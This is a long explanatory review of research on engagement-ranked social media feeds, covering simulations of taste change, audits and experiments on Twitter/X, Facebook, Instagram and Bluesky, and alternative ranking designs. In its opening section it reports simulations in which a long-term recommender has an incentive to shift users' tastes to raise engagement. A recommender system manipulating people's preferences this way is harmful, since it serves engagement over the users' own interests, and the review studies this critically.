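Long-term training did best when its recommendations were judged by users' tastes at the time, but the same items scored slightly below zero when judged by the tastes users started with. A company can measure only the first row, because it can observe what people engage with now but not what they would have wanted otherwise. The penalty brought users much closer to their original tastes but reduced engagement by about 30%. Its high scores in the lower rows are expected, since the training rewarded all three measures.

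It isn't obvious whether a recommender should serve people's original tastes or their changed ones. Tastes change for good reasons, such as learning to enjoy jazz, and a feed that held everyone to their original tastes would be bad. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for how tastes would change without a recommender. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a good objective when a system can influence what people want. Each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

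All the results so far on changing users come from simulations that assume recommendations change tastes. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

The closest evidence from a working platform is a randomised experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). The platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from what people did during it and changed the mix of categories it showed them. The experiment doesn't show a recommender making people easier to engage, since the campaign changed people's behaviour first and the recommender then adapted to it, perhaps by detecting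 interests they already had.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement ranking argue that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than survey answers are. *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the technical case for behavioural data: they are more plentiful than ratings, don't depend on how each person reads a rating scale, and record what people do instead of what they say. For example, someone who likes to think of themselves as a documentary watcher may say in a survey that they want documentaries.

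Cunningham (2023) adds in *Ranking by Engagement* that in platforms' experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more than people with chronological ones. Returning month after month is better evidence than long visits that people think the feed is worth having. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to begin one.

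However, it shows only that the benefit is above zero. The user in the first table keeps coming back while the welfare of a visit falls from 10 to 1, so conflict between the two selves remains a problem. The defence is stronger against the objection that measurement is poor, since plentiful data reduce noise. It does not address changed preferences, because a user whose tastes have shifted towards the feed would also return.

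There is good evidence that personalised ranking can benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings gave users substantially more value than a bestseller list that was the same for everyone, though some users gained much more than others. That comparison doesn't show whether a personalised ranking with a different objective would have done better still.

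Platforms can also reply that they already count negative signals, as X does with taps on "Not interested". Counting these signals does help correct poor measurement, and Shirali's result suggests that it also helps with conflicting preferences. But the user has to stop and press the button, which someone scrolling on impulse tends not to do. People also won't complain about items they have come to like, so this defence doesn't address changed preferences.

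Thorburn and colleagues argue that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces their simplified scoring formula, which adds 3 times the chance of a comment and subtracts 10 times the chance that the post is clickbait. A 30% chance of clickbait therefore cancels out a certain comment. The formula also subtracts points for fake accounts and low-quality news.

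These terms correct measurement failures that the company has already recognised. They don't address an accurate, well-made video that keeps someone up until three in the morning, or a gradual change in taste. The philosopher Brown argues that feeds still frustrate people's second-order desires, the ones they endorse on reflection, because feeds rely on behaviour that gives too little information about those desires.

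The hardest defence to answer is that some harmful demand comes from users themselves. Many people want angry political posts and would still want them after careful thought, so for them engagement is an accurate measure of what they want. The feed may not have shaped their tastes either. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. Krueger and colleagues note that an audience can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind, because inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away.

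This is a strong reply to the claim that deployed feeds shift users' preferences to raise engagement, as long as there is no direct evidence that they do. It is weaker against the problem of conflicting selves, because a record of heavy use doesn't show which self wanted the content. Like all the models above, it also leaves out harm to other people. A feed could give every user exactly what they want on reflection and still spread lies about someone who never uses it.

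Critics of engagement ranking must explain why a company should favour what users want on reflection over what they choose in the moment. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that favours "enrichment", the lasting benefit of an item, over temptation. The researchers argue that this doesn't impose any morality on users, because users' own preferences define both qualities. They also suggest letting people choose at the start between this recommender and one based on engagement. Choosing the engagement feed before scrolling would be much better evidence that someone wants it than hours of viewing.

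## What does ranking by engagement change in what people see and think?

Researchers have also measured the effects of real feeds, mostly by comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological baseline, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Amplification is how much more often an item appears under one ranking than under another.

Researchers have paid most attention to posts that attack political opponents, which they had good reason to expect engagement ranking to amplify. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about the political out-group, the side the poster opposes, drew especially many comments and reactions, above all Facebook's "angry" reaction. Facebook's ranking had rewarded comments and reactions since 2018. But the link between hostility and engagement doesn't show how much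 ranking increases people's exposure to hostile posts, because people who enjoy angry posts may simply follow angry accounts.

### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of Twitter's engagement ranking from people's choices of whom to follow. The researchers preregistered their audit, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets the ranking had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

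Engagement ranking picked angrier political tweets. According to an earlier version of the paper, 62% of them expressed anger, compared with 52% of political tweets in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the tweeter's political opponents, compared with 38%. Much of the hostility came from people's own choices, though, since it was also common in the chronological set.

The other effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, which makes questions with different scales comparable. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle to about the 58th percentile. Tweets from the engagement ranking made readers 0.27 SD angrier and 0.12 SD happier, and made them feel 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents. The researchers had predicted that readers would be happier but also less angry, because Twitter tests its rankings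 for how well they bring people back, and people seemed more likely to return to a feed that put them in a good mood.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking 0.06 SD higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. This is good evidence against the claim that the ranking gives people the angry posts they would choose themselves if they had finer control than a "follow" button. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred. Because participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, the study doesn't support making every feed chronological.

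The participants were younger than typical Twitter users, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is also unlike scrolling past them. The participants judged the tweets for anger and hostility, but the results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead.

Engagement ranking also influences the chronological baseline, which is a harder problem. People who post learn which posts the ranking promotes and write more of them, and users discover accounts to follow through the ranked feed. A comparison at a single moment misses both effects, so engagement ranking may have changed Twitter more than the audit could measure.

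### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli's team then used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement ranking.

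The feed based on stated preferences also risked becoming an echo chamber, where people mostly see views they already hold. The engagement ranking had not created one. It raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% in the chronological set to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. The stated-preference feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. It became less hostile mainly by dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement ranking.

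Another audit found signs that Twitter's own ranking could narrow what people saw. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) report that for 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified tweets from the far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, with a wide margin of error (5% to 43%). The two audits may differ because this figure covers only accounts that people already followed, while Twitter's ranked feed could also show them tweets from strangers with other views.

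The echo-chamber risk may also be partly due to the small pool of tweets. There were only about twenty to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few civil tweets from the other side may have been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side. But no one has scrolled through either version. Both were made by reordering tweets that people had already rated one at a time, so neither can show whether people would keep coming back to such a feed or what authors would write for it.

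### Do amplified posts match people's values?

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's "For You" feed. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and used a browser extension to collect each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. X amplified posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and showed fewer that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

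To compare this pattern with what people said they valued, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, and a feed favours them in the order security, caring, nature, tradition. Three values are one place apart and security is three places apart, so

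correlation = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / (4 × (16 − 1)) = −0.2

A single value that moves from last place to first is enough to produce a slightly negative correlation.

The posts available from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their own values, compared with −0.15 for the values that X amplified. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but X tended to pick the posts that suited them less. The mismatch is statistically clear but weak, and far from a reversal of what people care about.

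The results differed by party:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values linked to the user's reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values linked to the user's likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values linked to the user's replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The researchers base their explanation on the last three rows. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, according to the 2023 code that Epstein's team cites. If a Democrat argues with a post, the system predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more, which leads to more arguments. The team suggests that this happens less with Republicans because the most popular posts on X fit their values better, so they have less to argue with.

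This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, according to the paper. If that percentage applies to those 961 actions, the bottom row of the table is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally. The news site 404 Media also notes, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the exact reason for the party gap is unclear.

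The gap between the parties is better supported, because a preregistered replication also found it. The replication gave −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the mismatch seems real for Democrats, but for Republicans even its direction is uncertain. X could produce such a gap by applying one formula to everyone, which would fit Democrats worse if they care more about the values that X amplifies less.

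### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The audits describe what people see, but to find out whether a feed changes what they think, researchers have to assign people to different feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studying 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

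The design amounts to two experiments. One compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compares people who started on the algorithm and switched it off with those who kept it.

| Difference compared with people who did not switch, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
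| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched the algorithm on moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. That would take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

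The comparison that tested switching the algorithm off included 3,759 people, so a small sample can't explain why it found no effect. The comparison that did find an effect included only 1,206, which is a reason for some caution about that result. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly moving, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

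Participants did not switch parties, and the algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The algorithm seems to have changed people's opinions on particular issues without changing their party loyalties.

### How the feed could leave a lasting mark

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still nearly twice as common as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

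People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Participants who switched the algorithm off did not unfollow the accounts they had picked up earlier, so many of the choices that the ranking had encouraged remained in place.

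The experiment did not prove this explanation of why the two switches had different effects, although it is a good one. The researchers did not randomly assign people to follow activists, and only 599 participants supplied feed data at the end. People who started on the chronological feed, which takes some effort to choose, were also older, better educated and more interested in news than the other group. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to what it shows them.

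### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only one kind of post in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed, and a language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in more detail.

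The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, raising exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The margins of error extend almost to zero, to 0.15 and −0.17, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. The researchers compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between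 American parties, which makes two points sound large. The study did not test whether the effect would last for a second week.

Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, and seeing more raised it by the same amount. Emotions did not differ significantly in the next day's survey, so the effect on feelings towards the other party outlasted the effect on anger, at least for a day.

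A platform can make a kind of post almost invisible without deleting any of it. Chenyan Jia, one of the study's researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. Exposure still fell by 91%, because few people scroll far enough to see posts ranked at the bottom.

The changes had no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones. A feed ranked by engagement may therefore show people a lot of hostility partly because it shows them a lot of politics.

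### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments on chronological feeds found no significant effect on attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments, which ran in autumn 2020 with Meta's cooperation. The researchers moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left others on the usual ranking. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on both services. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

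Of two related Facebook experiments, one removed reshared posts from users' feeds and the other reduced posts from like-minded sources. Neither measurably changed polarisation, though removing reshares lowered users' news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations.

These null results are precise, but small effects are still possible. In a post about the three experiments, Cunningham (2023) calculates that they rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD. Polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD over four decades, or a little under 0.03 SD a year, so the experiments could have missed an increase or decrease smaller than roughly one year's growth.

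Cunningham thinks the combined effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. The experiments changed participants' feeds for a few weeks but not those of their friends and family, and Facebook had already cut partisan content before they began. An undetected effect of 0.03 SD multiplied by 20 would be 0.6 SD, more than half of the growth in polarisation over four decades. The multiplier is a rough guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Polarisation was increasing for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest among Americans who used the internet least, and many other countries have not seen a similar rise.

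### How the results fit together

The experiments on attitudes differ in what they changed and what they measured:

| Experiment | Platform and date | Change to the feed | Feelings between parties | Policy and current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | No effect detected | No effect detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm off | No effect detected | No effect detected |
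| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on | No effect detected | More conservative by 0.12 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | Warmer or colder by about 2 points in 100 | Not a main outcome |

On all three platforms, people who lost their algorithmic feed kept their opinions. This doesn't show that algorithms have no effect on opinions, because most of these people had already used one for a long time. If algorithms affect opinions mainly by introducing people to accounts that they go on following, the effect would show up only in people who were new to the algorithm. The 2020 experiments didn't switch the algorithm on for anyone, so they can neither confirm nor contradict the finding that doing so on X changed some views.

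Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which attitudes it measures. Gauthier's team found no change in party loyalty or affective polarisation, even among people who switched X's algorithm on, so a study that asked only about parties would have missed the algorithm's effect. These attitudes are usually stable, and a few weeks of different posts may do little to them, while opinions about a current prosecution or a foreign leader are easier to change.

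Piccardi's experiment changed how people felt about the opposing party, and low precision doesn't explain why the Meta experiments found nothing similar. If the comparison with three years of rising hostility is roughly right, a change that large would be about 0.08 SD, which the Meta experiments should have detected. This check is only approximate because the two measures differ. A better explanation is that Piccardi's team directly changed the amount of hostile content, whereas Facebook's chronological feed reduced uivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have partly offset each other.

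Switching to a chronological feed also has different effects on different platforms. On Facebook and Instagram, it gave people more political content. On X in 2023, it gave them slightly less, 46.5% of posts instead of 50.2%. Politics was a much smaller part of Facebook in 2020, at about 14% of what people saw, according to figures Cunningham reproduces. The studies defined politics differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that there was more political content on X for a ranking change to affect.

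The Twitter audit's finding that engagement ranking made people feel worse about their opponents is also consistent with the null results. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, whereas the Meta researchers asked about general attitudes weeks into the experiment. Many reactions to single posts probably fade, as the anger in Piccardi's experiment did within a day.

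### X has changed its ranking since these studies

All the data on X in these studies come from 2023 and 2024, before the company moved to its Grok-based ranking in January 2026. Epstein's paper, for example, describes feeds from the autumn of 2024, although it appeared on 17 August 2026, four days after X published its weights.

X's formula still favours replies over likes, so posts that people want to argue with can do well. But the published weights can't show whether the new feed is more or less hostile than the old one, or whether it still favours conservative posts, so someone would have to repeat the audits to find out.

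Engagement ranking can select posts people say they don't want, and this general finding depends much less on the details of one system than the size and political direction of the effect do. The size and direction also depend on which authors are active and what is in the news.

### Effects and intent

The experiment with 4,965 users is good evidence that X's feed in 2023 made some people's opinions more conservative, but not that anyone at X wanted this. A formula that rewarded replies could produce the same feed as a deliberate boost for conservative posts, if those posts were attracting many replies at the time.

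Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that the changes in opinion may be a by-product of ranking for attention (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026).

Several findings support this view. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one. X also promoted activists and showed fewer posts from news outlets, whether they were liberal or conservative. Gauthier's team cites an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought Twitter, so his ownership isn't needed to explain the basic tilt.

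This evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate boost. The like counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a post that X shows to more people has more chances to collect likes. A tilt that existed in 2016 could have grown under a new owner, and a single experiment in 2023 can't show whether it did. The null results from Facebook and Instagram don't prove good intentions either, since a company could try to sway its users and fail.

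## What happens when a feed is built for a different goal?

Milli's and Piccardi's teams reordered posts that Twitter or X had already picked. Other researchers have built feeds around different goals, and a few companies have added such goals to their own formulas. They have tried four main alternatives: using people's ratings, letting users choose which values the feed favours, favouring posts that appeal to both sides of a political divide, and taking instructions in ordinary language.

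Any of these could reduce a platform's engagement. How much it falls matters when judging the company's incentives, because refusing an improvement that would reduce engagement slightly is stronger evidence of its priorities than refusing one that would reduce it a lot.

### A survey answer as one more term

Facebook asks some people watching Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that learns from the answers. The model uses the main ranking model's predictions to estimate the probability that a viewer is satisfied with a video. Facebook adds this estimate to its scoring formula and also uses it earlier, to find candidate videos to score.

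As at YouTube, the model makes up for the small number of survey answers, but more than a third of its matches are still wrong. Viewers agreed with 63.2% of the matches it identified, up from 48.3% with Facebook's older rule of thumb.

Surveys can also be biased, because people who answer may differ from people who scroll past. Meta gives some answers more weight to correct for this, but weighting works only for differences it can observe. The company lists survey bias and users with little history among the problems it still has to work on.

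In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention and more niche, high-quality videos, but gives no figure for time spent. The better ratings are partly to be expected, since the model learned to predict answers to the same question. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests the old formula was missing videos people wanted, even by the company's own standards.

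The wording of the question limits what the new term can fix. A gambler may truthfully say that a casino video matches their interests, but might answer differently if asked whether it was worth their time.

The effect of a survey term also depends on its weight. In the earlier example with a reply weight of 10, Post B beat Post A by 0.64 to 0.20. Suppose the survey model gives Post A a 70% chance of a good rating and Post B a 30% chance. Post A overtakes Post B only if the survey weight w satisfies

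0.20 + 0.7w > 0.64 + 0.3w

which means w must exceed 1.1. With a lower weight, the company could truthfully say that it uses surveys while these two posts stayed in the same order. Meta describes its boost for well-matched videos as "modest" and does not give the weight.

Outside researchers have also worked with Meta employees on a Facebook feed that responds to users' feedback. Their WIRED article, *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, describes changing the ranking for several months for users who opt in. A test of that length on the platform itself could show whether people who get what they ask for come back less often. The article describes the test's design but reports no results, so it is evidence that Meta was willing to run such a test but not of what the test would cost the company.

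### Rewarding constructive posts on Bluesky

A platform can also include a post's quality, which software judges from the text, in its ranking formula. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a *Nature* study led by William Brady of Northwestern University, tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms, so the researchers could build each feed themselves instead of altering a company's.

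The "diversified extremity" feed still favoured posts that people were likely to engage with. Among posts about politics and social issues, it also raised constructive ones and lowered toxic ones. It held back "super posters", accounts that posted more than five times in 24 hours. It ranked other posts by predicted engagement alone.

The team first tried a simple version on a week of posts from May 2024:

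score = log(likes) × (0.965 × toxic + 1.02 × constructive) / (toxic + constructive)

A classifier estimates the probability that each post is toxic or constructive. The feed multiplies a purely toxic post's score by 0.965 and a purely constructive one's by 1.02, so a toxic post needs about 1,480 likes to match a constructive post with 1,000. Even this small adjustment reduced the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among Bluesky posts in general. The constructive share rose from 0.9% to 2.0%.

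In the main experiment, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed showed about 37% more political and morally outraged content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The diversified feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, but still more moral, emotional and partisan material than Bluesky as a whole.

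People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. The diversified feed made these estimates more accurate. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than engagement-feed users did.

The enjoyment result is good evidence against the idea that people like a feed less when it contains less outrage. It is weaker as a comparison with commercial platforms, because the researchers built their own imitation of an engagement feed. X or Facebook have far more data and could probably build one that people enjoy more. Bluesky's users also lean left.

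The experiment can't show how much user time a platform would lose, because participants were instructed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. These instructions also weaken the finding that the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

### Values the user has chosen

Classifying posts as toxic or constructive leaves the choice of goal to whoever designs the feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave that choice to users. A language model labels each post for the 19 Schwartz values that Epstein's team used in its audit of X, and the user decides how much each value should count:

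score = sum over all values (user's weight × how strongly the post expresses the value)

This has the same form as an engagement formula, but none of its terms predicts what the user will do. If a user gave caring a high weight and dominance a negative one, a post about a neighbour's kindness would move up the feed whether or not the user was likely to reply to it.

The researchers re-ranked people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they took the weight for each value from a questionnaire, and in the second, people adjusted the controls and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new ranking beside X's own, without labels, and tried to pick out the one that followed their values. They could tell the two apart, though less easily when they had combined many values.

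Across 188 feeds re-ranked by values their users chose, the new order had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 with X's order. Kendall's tau is the share of post pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. A value of 0.06 means the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from a random order. X's ranking was therefore almost no help in predicting which posts would come first under the users' chosen values.

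However, people may recognise the new feed in a side-by-side test without preferring it. Such a test doesn't show whether they would be happier with the feed after a month, or how much less they might use it.

Stated values could also narrow what people see. Someone who turns up tradition and turns down independent thought may stop seeing good arguments against their own customs. The feed that Milli's team built from stated preferences similarly dropped many posts from the other political side. Using many values might protect against this, but it also made the feeds harder to recognise.

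People don't always choose a narrow feed, though. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young American adults to put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants prioritised accuracy and diversity while keeping some entertaining posts, and they rated the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. Its news sources were also more reliable. But the researchers had selected people whose behaviour already differed from what they said they wanted, and the participants were rating their own work. People may also have better intentions when they choose news for someone else than when they choose it for themselves.

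### Posts that appeal to both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people approve of across a social or political divide. One version estimates how valuable and interesting Republicans and Democrats would each find a post, from 1 to 5, and uses the lower number as the post's score. If an attack on a senator gets 5 from one party and 2 from the other, while a report on hospital waiting times gets 3 from both, the attack has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. The bridging rule still ranks the report higher, because it scores the report 3 and the attack 2.

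In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this rule and four others, three of which had won a competition among researchers, on 9,386 Americans. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit. The table gives the effects on affective polarisation and users' experience, in standard deviations. "Experience" combines answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. A negative number means a worse experience.

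| Change to the feed | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042 | −0.016 |
| Raise constructive posts only | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 |
| Add posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
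| All five combined | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The combined effect on polarisation is statistically significant, as are the effects of adding news and of lowering toxic posts while raising constructive ones. The combined effect is also very small, about the size of effect that the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram could have missed. The study had ten main outcomes, so one modest result could be due to chance. All five estimates point in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because every group was compared with the same control group.

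The rule that came closest to pure bridging had the smallest estimated effect, but this may be due more to how it was tested than to the idea itself. The researchers used a small OpenAI language model, rather than people from either party, to predict what an average Republican and an average Democrat would think of the posts. They did not systematically check its predictions.

A social goal can conflict with what users enjoy. Adding news reduced polarisation most, but it also led to the worst reported experiences and did not measurably improve users' knowledge of the news. Ranking toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher looks like the better choice, since it reduced polarisation nearly as much with no detectable loss in experience.

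Across the five changes, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Average use in the study was low, so these are changes of roughly −7%, −11% and +11% respectively. Total time on the three platforms fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

Stray and colleagues conclude that better algorithms need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. That is fair for X but generous for Facebook, where the 7% loss is more than three times the gain from LinkedIn's new ranking model. A company would probably take a loss of that size seriously. Meta would bear that loss, and a gain on X would not help it. The extension also worked only on computers, so some people may have moved to their phones.

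The increase on X is still useful because it means X was not getting as much time from these users as it could. The low weight on viewing time in its later formula suggests that X may have been aiming for something else.

Choosing a social goal for everyone also gives power to whoever chooses it. In the version that challenged stereotypes, the researchers excluded posts that a language model scored as strongly partisan, very pessimistic or conspiratorial, and team members set the cut-offs by looking at examples. Those choices are defensible in an experiment with volunteers, but a government or an owner could use the same method to suppress criticism by calling it divisive. The bridging rule can suppress valid criticism even when it is applied honestly, since a true report of one party's corruption may appeal to only one side.

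Ranking by engagement is also a choice of goal, so keeping the present formula doesn't avoid the problem. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict more constructive, not remove it. But users of a real platform could judge that claim only if they knew which posts the new rule ranked lower.

### Instructions in plain language

Letting people tell a feed what they want would give them more power over it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that does this for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. A user might ask to see more "scientific fun facts" or to avoid video games. The extension continues to show short questions as they scroll. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding gaming to the list of things to avoid.

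Compass can't edit YouTube's scoring formula, so it changes YouTube's predictions by simulating the behaviour of a person with the user's stated preferences. It also inserts and removes videos directly. A platform could do the same thing more simply by adding a term to its scoring formula for how well each video fits the user's instructions.

The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version that waited for users to state their preferences and start each update themselves. Fifteen people took part for ten days:

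| | Compass | Version that waits for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on wanted videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Ease-of-use score | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The first row supports the objection that few people use controls. Participants in the second group almost never revised their preferences, even though they had agreed to test a tool for changing their feed. Some forgot the tool was there. The other rows suggest that the problem is partly design, because people answered when prompted. The two versions got similar scores for ease of use, even though constant questions could have been annoying, and the feeds were about equally varied.

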